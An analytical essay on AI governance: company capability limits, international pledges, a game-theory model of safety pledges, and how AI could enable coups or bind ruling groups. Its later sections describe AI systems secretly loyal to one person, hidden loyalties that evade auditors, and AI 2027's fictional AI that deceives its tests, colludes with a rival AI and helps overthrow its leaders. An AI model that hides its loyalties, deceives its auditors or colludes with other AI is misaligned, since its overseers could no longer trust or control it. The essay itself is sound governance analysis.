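OpenAI has focused on finding a limit that several companies could share. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can better understand and monitor AI. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify exactly what progress in monitoring would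 be enough, how to measure it or who would verify it.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as companies showed they had adequate safeguards. They also described a pause that OpenAI had made in September, to its real competitive disadvantage, without knowing what standards its rivals were applying.

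On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. Much of what a model can do now comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards it for completing tasks, and perplexity doesn't reflect this. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. Pretraining loss is another way of expressing perplexity, and a lower figure means better prediction.

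| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It would also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to maximize a score instead of doing what their developers want. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

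Both companies say they want shared limits, but they disagree about what to measure. This looks more like a coordination problem, such as two people choosing where to meet, than a prisoner's dilemma, at least until a limit stops one of them from releasing something valuable.

### Promises between states

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to one another about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

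The American and Chinese understandings are looser still. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

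Part of this understanding may hold without any promise, because no leader wants to lose control of his own weapons. Weapons that work better when they don't have to wait for a human are a harder case. Without a written text, the two sides could easily disagree about whether using them breaks the understanding.

The table compares the main pledges and proposals.

| | Binding? | What outsiders can check | Who could respond to a breach |
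|---|---|---|---|
| **White House commitments, 2023** | No | What the companies choose to publish | Staff, customers and the press; the government, by making rules |
| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | No | Whether a framework exists | The same, in each company's own country |
| **White House accord, 2026** | Only "morally" | Little, unless the auditors' findings become public | Each company's own board; the government, by making rules |
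| **Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait** | No, but misleading investors is illegal | Little without access to the company | Investors, staff and customers |
| **OpenAI's proposed limits** | Not yet agreed | Perplexity, if companies report it honestly | Nobody named so far |
| **Paris Call, 2026** | No | Whether companies allow outside testing | The other signatories, mainly by criticism |
| **US–China understandings, 2026** | No | Almost nothing | The other government, by dropping its own restraint |

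### A model of pledges in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), uses an evolutionary model to study when such pledges would work. In the model, two teams race to build an AI system, and the winner earns a large prize. A team that skips safety precautions moves one and a half times as fast, but risks a disaster that destroys its winnings.

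Suppose the prize is worth 10,000 and a careful team takes 100 rounds to win it. Two careful teams share the prize and earn 50 each per round. A careless team racing a careful one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth 150 per round, and two careless teams earn 75 each. If carelessness leads to disaster half the time, it halves these last two figures. Leaving out some small running costs and profits, the payoffs are:

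| | Other team is careful | Other team is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 50, 50 | 0, 75 |
| **Careless** | 75, 0 | 37.5, 37.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 70 per cent risk of disaster, a careless team would earn only 45 against a careful one, so the race would become a stag hunt. Below a risk of about 33 per cent, both teams do better if both are careless, but this counts only the teams' own losses. If a disaster also hurt other people, caution would be worthwhile at much lower risks.

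Han and colleagues then let the teams pledge to be careful. A pledge takes effect only if both teams make it, and a team that refuses can be careless without penalty. If a team breaks the pledge, the other team or an outside institution can slow that team down.

In part of the range where the teams face a dilemma, the most successful type of team pledges to be careful, keeps its word if its rival also pledges, and punishes a rival that cheats. If the rival won't pledge, this type is careless too. The pledge therefore protects a careful team from openly careless rivals, because the team no longer has to be careful alone.

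With the payoffs above, a rival that pledged dishonestly would still get 75 instead of 50, so the penalty has to remove that gain. In one version, the penalty cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the honest team's from 1 to 0.7, which puts the honest team ahead. In another, punishing a cheat stops the honest team's own progress, and some cheats survive.

The model therefore supports pledges backed by an effective penalty. It applies less to the White House accord, which has none. But Han and colleagues suggest that damage to the reputation of those who break a pledge could serve as the penalty, and AI companies depend on their reputations.

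### Why a company might keep its word anyway

Staff, customers and investors can all harm a company that breaks a pledge. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He has seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

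This is enforcement, even though no government is involved. So a company may keep its pledge because it gave its word or because it needs to hire engineers. The evidence on AI pledges doesn't let us separate these motives as clearly as Vanberg's experiment did by switching partners.

Pledges may still be useful for the information they reveal. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return. If the companies are in something like a stag hunt, such exchanges could make each more confident that the others will hold back.

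Checking a pledge can be more burdensome than keeping it. Competition makes outside checks necessary, but it also gives companies a reason to limit them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. But Mowshowitz reports that companies have only partly delivered the access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. The same difficulty affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, could publish its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

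Pledges can also lead to regulation. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the signatories of the 2026 accord accepted that it might make sense to turn its terms into law. Something like this has already happened in California, where a 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The pledges succeeded here by leading to enforcement, since voluntary frameworks had given legislators something to copy. Several of the people making pledges want more enforcement. Amodei doesn't think self-regulation is enough, and The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development.

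The main reason for doubt is that companies have rarely had to give up much to keep a pledge. Anthropic's six-week delay was a real sacrifice if a rival used the time to catch up, but the company kept releasing products. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches adds that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay. OpenAI's pause in September is better evidence that a company will accept some loss, though outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of how much it lost.

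Companies often cite China as a reason not to slow down too much. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that restraint would shrink the United States' lead less than many people expect. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies held their models back for longer, their Chinese competitors would have less to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. This makes a joint pledge by all the American companies look less risky. It is less reassuring for a company that slows down alone, because its closest rivals are American.

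## Whether AI could bind the people who control it

A company or government that has pledged to be careful with AI can always break its pledge. Very capable AI might make this harder, because people could build systems that refuse to help anyone break an agreement. But it could let one member of a ruling group rule without the others, which would make breaking an agreement with them more tempting.

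### Power without supporters

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), an essay for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team that gives only the author's own views, describes the modern state as the product of long bargaining. The state needs soldiers and police to use force on its behalf, officials to run its offices, and workers to fund it through their taxes. If autonomous weapons replace the soldiers and data centres produce the state's income, ordinary people may have little left to bargain with, even if they can still vote.

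Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, applies this idea to seizures of power. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategic planning, and describe three ways it could help a small group, or even one person, take over a country.

The simplest way to use AI in a coup is to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. Plotters have to convince human soldiers that the coup will succeed, but they wouldn't have to convince robots that obey one person. They also wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

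Suppose the five now share an AI system far ahead of any other, and control of it is worth 100 points, or 20 for each member. As before, three plotters splitting the prize need a chance of success above 60 per cent, while a lone plotter needs only 20 per cent. If AI can do the work of two accomplices, one person can carry out a plot that used to take three, and the plot becomes worthwhile at a third of the previous chance of success.

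Human accomplices also have more to fear because, as Forethought points out, a successful plotter could replace even his closest allies with AI. Suppose each accomplice expects a third of the prize but thinks he has only an even chance of keeping it. Even if the plot is certain to succeed, joining is worth about 17 points to him, less than the 20 he already has. This fear protects the group against conspiracies, but not against a member who can act without accomplices.

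An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one member while appearing to serve the group. As AI does more of the work of building new AI, that loyalty could pass from one system to its successors. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional character, Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any person. He fears that the Pentagon will turn it into a weapon, so he arranges for later systems to be loyal to him. When the president moves towards war, Reeves uses the army's robots to take power. Selecting members for good intentions might not exclude someone like Reeves, because he starts out trying to prevent a disaster.

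A member with exclusive access to the best AI might not have to change the AI's loyalties. He could use it to get better strategic advice than the others, or to break into their computer systems. A chief executive could ask for unrestricted access on grounds of productivity, and a head of state on grounds of national security. The others might not know how capable the system was. In the coalition model, a trio with powers of 3, 4 and 5 was stable because everyone could see how strong the others were. If the member with a power of 4 secretly increased it to 10, he could remove the other two before they knew they were in danger.

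Developers can try to train an AI system to refuse certain orders from anyone, whereas an army can't choose what its soldiers will be loyal to. Several proposals for binding a ruling group depend on this kind of training.

### An AI that follows a procedure

The five could train their AI to obey only orders that they have approved by an agreed procedure. If Ann told it to shut out the other four, it would refuse. She would lose nothing by asking, so this is an option-removing device. The AI's task is also easier than that of the programs that cooperate by reading each other's code, because it only has to check whether the members have approved an order, not work out what they intend to do.

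Developers already write documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave, and they train the models to follow them. Forethought recommends that these documents tell AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. AI systems that do AI research should also refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Without this last rule, a member who couldn't misuse the current system could have it build one that he could misuse.

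Such rules are hard to write for the cases where they matter most. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim the law is on their side, and a clever leader could use AI to prepare a convincing legal argument for a coup. AI 2027, a fictional forecast of how superintelligence might arrive, suggests that military AI could follow its own best interpretation of the law or stay out of the dispute and leave it to human soldiers. The second option works only while there are enough human soldiers to settle the dispute.

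### Requiring several approvals

Another remedy is to prevent anyone from taking a grave step alone. Forethought suggests that orders to military AI should need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a veto for judges. Inside an AI company, several people would have to review the code used to build a model, and different teams would control different stages of its development. Anyone who wanted to use a version without safeguards would need permission from others.

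These are forms of the two-key lock, so they also remove options. They protect the group from one disloyal member but do little against a majority. If three of the five members can approve any order, they can order the AI to exclude the other two. In the coalition model, a group of five nearly equal members usually contained a trio with a reason to do so.

Rivalry is another source of protection. Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's systems would not reach all of an army's weapons. Ball similarly wants to set power against power, as the founders of the United States did, and thinks neither extreme decentralisation nor written rules alone will be enough. But a balance of power is a form of enforcement, though possibly a good one, because it depends on other parties resisting a takeover, and they could decide not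 to.

### An AI that upholds a constitution

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could hold people to an agreement for a very long time. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people can, would let people preserve a detailed set of goals and build institutions that competently pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

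Human constitutions fail much sooner, partly because the people who run them die, change their minds or reinterpret the text. AI systems needn't die, and their operators can store exact copies of them. Suppose the group keeps three copies of its constitution in different places, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of damage a year. If the group compares the copies every year and goes with the majority, it can get the wrong text only when at least two copies are damaged in the same year. The chance of that is about 0.03 per cent, and more copies would reduce it further.

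Even if an agreement's text is preserved, people may disagree about what it means in a situation its writers never imagined. To settle such disputes, the institution could also store the AI system that originally understood the agreement. It could ask a fresh copy for each ruling, so that the system's views would not drift over the centuries.

The institution would also need enough power to defend itself, and people would have to know how to give AI the goals they intended. If both conditions held, five people could write down how they would share control and have AI enforce the agreement. The type of commitment device would depend on how the AI works. An AI that only refuses to take part in a breach removes an option, while one that imposes a fixed loss on a defector and can't be stopped is an automatic-penalty device.

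An AI that can decide for itself whether to punish would be an enforcer, and like a human enforcer strong enough to punish every member, it would be the new ruler. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AI, treats an AI that becomes a dictator as one form of the old problem of unchecked power. The five members would escape their distrust of one another only by trusting the AI more than they trust any member.

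### Chips, and an AI built by rivals

Governments that distrust each other's software might still agree about hardware. The most capable AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than copies of a program. AI 2027 describes a scheme in which the United States and China each register their best chips with the other. A secure box around each chip checks that the chip does only what their agreement allows. Both countries help design the boxes and supervise their installation, and inspectors look for signs of tampering.

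A chip that blocks forbidden software removes the option of running it, while a chip that only reports what it is running makes a breach easier to detect but still relies on somebody to respond. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government project have a team to develop these methods, so that they are available if countries decide to limit AI.

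Either side might hide some chips. If AI research is limited mainly by computing power, a secret data centre with 5 per cent of a country's former capacity would do research at about 5 per cent of the country's old speed. This matters less if both countries keep their registered chips running on permitted research, because the secret project would fall further behind that research. If they switched off all their registered chips, the secret project would be the only one making progress, and after ten years it would have done about six months' work at the old speed.

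AI 2027 takes the idea furthest in one of its two endings, in which two countries replace their separate AI systems with one they built together. The overriding purpose of the new system, Consensus-1, is to uphold their treaty, even if someone later orders it not to or tries to retrain it. New chips can run only treaty-abiding AI. The countries don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run the new AI, a leader who wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against the AI systems at home.

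The table shows how these remedies work and what might defeat them.

| | What it does | Kind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI that obeys only approved orders** | Refuses one member's order | Option removed | A hidden loyalty |
| **Several approvals for grave steps** | Stops anyone acting alone | Option removed | Keyholders who join forces |
| **AI that upholds a constitution** | Refuses or punishes a breach | Option removed or automatic penalty | Mistakes that nobody can correct |
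| **Chips that run only permitted AI** | Blocks forbidden uses | Option removed | Hidden chips and tampering |
| **AI built jointly by rivals** | Keeps either side from using AI against the other | Mostly option removed | A builder who cheats |
| **Records of AI use open to every member** | Reveals a breach | Neither; helps enforcement | Nobody acts on the records |
| **A switch that lets any member shut down the AI** | Stops a defector | Enforcement | Misuse, or reluctance to use it |

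Most of these devices remove options. Penalties fixed in advance work poorly against such a large prize. A member who goes from 20 points to 100 gains 80, so he would have to stake more than 80 to be deterred from a takeover that was certain to succeed. Few people own anything worth four times their share of the most powerful technology in the world. He might also be able to take his stake back once he had won.

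### The oversight committee in AI 2027

AI 2027 also describes a committee whose members try to bind one another. In this ending, the US government has merged the leading American AI companies into one project, run by a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Several members have thought about taking over the world.

Nobody has tried to take over so far. Some members of the group have scruples, while others worry that their allies or the AI would lose their nerve and betray them. Those who are tempted tell themselves that they have to act before someone else does. An executive and a president, for example, could each sincerely regard a takeover as self-defence. The executive might fear that the president will order the AI to be loyal to him, and the president might fear leaving so much power with an executive nobody elected.

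The committee adopts several safeguards. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. The AI prioritizes the committee's formally approved orders over those of any individual leader, and it must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future systems. Every member can read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI, so no one can secretly ask it how to get rid of the others.

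The first test comes with a presidential election. The AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the members don't all support the same candidate. They eventually agree to give both major parties equal access. The commitment devices keep them from deciding in secret, but they choose equal access partly out of shared principle and partly because any member could expose an unfair arrangement.

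The safeguards could also make mistakes hard to correct. If full committee approval requires every member to agree, and each independently supports a sensible change 95 per cent of the time, a committee of ten will approve it only 60 per cent of the time, and a committee of twenty 36 per cent.

The story helps show how the safeguards fit together, but it isn't evidence that they would work, since the ending in which the committee stays intact was chosen. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog would still like to see several scenarios explored, including a power struggle within such a group.

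### A governing board for an AGI project

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how such a board could end up with more power than any government if AGI led quickly to superintelligence. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say over the first AGI's goals or rules, including any unclear passages and later amendments. A private company is less likely to gain that much power, because its own government could step in first.

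The note therefore favors a project run by several democratic governments, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It also recommends fixing each country's share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could create huge numbers of digital citizens and outvote everyone else. Fixed shares address that problem, but not the risk that one country becomes much stronger than its partners.

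Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a possible board with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most questions alone, while the other eight would share 15 per cent. More countries could join later.

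The major decisions, which are changing the AI's basic goals, releasing model weights and deploying a model, would require both two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four of the smaller founders could therefore block the United States, even though they would have few votes.

A vote wouldn't stop a country from sending soldiers into a data centre, and half the project's data centres would be in the United States. The proposal therefore includes two protections against an American takeover. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could reassemble them unless six of them agreed. The leaders of all nine countries would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

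Dividing the weights is a device that removes options. The switches are closer to enforcement, because a government that saw a takeover would have to decide whether to use them. Using them would also stop the defector from going further, much as expelling a member does.

If any one government could use a switch alone, one might also shut the project down by mistake or to extract a concession. If each of the nine had a 2 per cent chance per year of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 17 per cent per year. Requiring two governments to act together would make such shutdowns much rarer, but a country planning a takeover would have fewer governments to win over.

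Hastings-Woodhouse considers an AI project run by the United States alone, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal authority to approve or reject key decisions, such as whether to train a new model. Auditors inside the project would check how it handled risks, and staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Unlike a ruling group, this board would be accountable to someone. But the protection works only if Congress can still make the project obey.

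### Is a group safer than one person?

Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, has argued that putting superintelligence under the control of very few people may be less dangerous than giving it to many, though he would rather nobody built it until people understand it better. Many people with rival systems might feel forced to attack first, and one of them might invent a weapon that nobody could defend against. A single ruler with secure power would have no rivals to fear and could safely be generous. Herd expects most people would become better in that position, but he puts the risk of getting a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 per cent.

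He thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, especially if the AI left the group's members nothing to gain from fighting one another. Their wishes would then roughly average out, and one cruel member could do little harm.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose each possible ruler has an independent 5 per cent chance of being horrible. In a group of five that decides by majority, the chance that at least three members are horrible is about 0.1 per cent. But the chance that at least one is horrible is 23 per cent. If members can fight for sole control and the most ruthless one tends to win, the group is considerably more dangerous than a single ruler picked at random.

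In a written debate with Herd, a writer using the name cousin_it rejects the idea that secure power makes people kinder. His example is King Leopold II, who treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. He thinks people have usually suffered more when their rulers had more power over them and answered to them less. If several rulers compete, those who spend the least on everyone else will have the most left for the contest and will tend to win.

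Cousin_it also doubts that an AI could restrain its owner with good advice, because rulers prefer advisers who agree with them and would reject an AI that didn't. This is a serious problem for devices that bind a single ruler, but less so for a group. Each of the five might like an AI that never refuses him, but he has good reason to want one that refuses the other four. An AI that refuses all of them may be the only one they can agree on.

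That reasoning applies only while they need one another's consent. It also doesn't cover how they would treat people outside the group, which worries cousin_it most. He would rather spread access to AI widely, and expects defences to improve along with weapons. He and Herd agree that it would be better not to build such powerful AI, or to build AI that follows human morality instead of obeying particular people.

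### Who checks the system?

An AI that binds five people is only as trustworthy as whoever trained it. If Bob's engineers did most of the training, the other four have to find out whether the AI secretly favours him. Forethought recommends giving independent auditors access to the model's inner workings, training data and training code. The auditors might still fail if their own AI is much weaker than the developer's.

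Several auditors are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 60 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty. Five who work independently will all miss it about 1 per cent of the time. If all five rely on the same tools and the same data from the developer, they may all miss it close to 40 per cent of the time.

Once the auditors have approved a system, the members can record a digital fingerprint of its weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Each member can keep a copy and regularly compare it with the fingerprint of the system in use. A match means the weights are the same ones the auditors approved, but the auditors could still have been wrong to approve them.

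Consensus-1 fails in this way. In AI 2027, China's leaders trust their own AI, which is secretly pursuing its own goals. American diplomats warn the leaders, who suspect a trick but agree to run tests on their own computers. The tests wrongly clear the system. That AI then makes a private bargain with its American counterpart, and the public treaty is a cover for it. Consensus-1 does hold the two AI systems to their bargain, but China's leaders have agreed to something quite different from what they think. A few years later, their own AI helps overthrow them.

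### Who can change it?

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends. Rules inside a company are the easiest to drop, and laws are harder. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI supplier on its own, so limits in the contract may survive even if one side changes its mind. Cancelling shared approvals or open records would take something away from other powerful people, who might resist.

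In that last case, the device still depends on enforcement, because Ann is deterred from switching off the approval rule by the prospect that the other four would respond. The rule still helps them because it turns a gradual gain in power, which they might overlook, into a single act they can recognise.

Forethought also argues that many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity came along, and wouldn't spend years creating one. A protection that a determined leader could remove may therefore still stop them.

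Making the device impossible to change would prevent anyone from weakening it but also preserve every mistake in it. Five people writing permanent instructions for a superintelligence would have to get them right the first time, even for conditions they have never seen.

Split weights, digital fingerprints and secure chips all depend on cryptography, and more capable AI might find weaknesses in the methods they use. A group that relied on these safeguards might have to keep replacing them as AI improved, and whoever installed each replacement would have a chance to tamper with it.

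### Before the lock closes

A commitment device can also cause trouble before it takes effect. Suppose Ann has a 30 per cent chance of seizing the AI today but would have none once the group installed an approval rule. Trying now is worth 30 points to her on average, and her share under the rule is worth 20, so the plan to install the rule gives her a reason to act first. If her chance were 15 per cent, she would prefer to wait.

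The group should therefore install the device before any member gets far ahead. Forethought argues similarly that as long as powerful people don't know who will be able to seize control, even the most ambitious of them has some reason to want protection from the others. A person loses that reason once he knows he will be the one.

If a gap already exists, the members can close it in small steps. In AI 2027, the United States and China replace their chips gradually and plan to finish at about the same time. If each replaces a tenth of its chips at every stage and checks the other's work before going on, neither can get more than a tenth ahead by cheating. They can also start with the most important chips, so that each soon has a lot to lose by breaking the agreement.

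This makes the exchange safer, but only once the AI exists. While someone is training it, the members can rely only on their promises, their inspectors and whatever power they have to punish a cheat.

### Stable for whom?

A device that prevents a power struggle within a ruling group only protects the members from one another, and it may make them harder to remove. In the past, people outside a ruling group have often gained influence when its members fell out and needed allies. Officers in divided military regimes, for example, have negotiated a return to civilian rule. Five people whose AI settled every quarrel, and whose robots did all the work, would not need allies outside the group.

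AI 2027's committee becomes entrenched in this way. An opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI, and the vice president replies that Congress is too slow. The vice president wins the election. Most people become much better off, but a tiny circle still controls the AI. The members ask whether anything should stop the committee from becoming too hungry for power, but mostly put off such questions because they have more urgent things to do.

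Forethought's note on world government accepts that a coalition of democracies would leave out most of the world, but argues that this matters less than avoiding a dictator. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people takes eight tenfold increases, while going from a few hundred million to all eight billion takes only about one more. This is a fair argument about how many moral views would have some influence. It is much less persuasive to the billions left out, who would have no vote under either a dictator or the coalition.

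The note also says that the people who design the first arrangement probably won't know what a good permanent one would look like, so it recommends a temporary one. The draft treaty in Forethought's other note would require members to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

By then, however, the board might control the most powerful AI in the world, and nobody outside could make it keep to the deadline. Outsiders would be safer if they shared control of the AI. For example, the AI could stop accepting the board's orders on a fixed date unless legislatures in the member countries had voted to renew the board's authority. The board's power would then expire by default, rather than depending on the board to give it up. Board members would have little reason to accept such a rule once they were secure, so outsiders would have to insist on it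 while the project still needed their money, chips and engineers.
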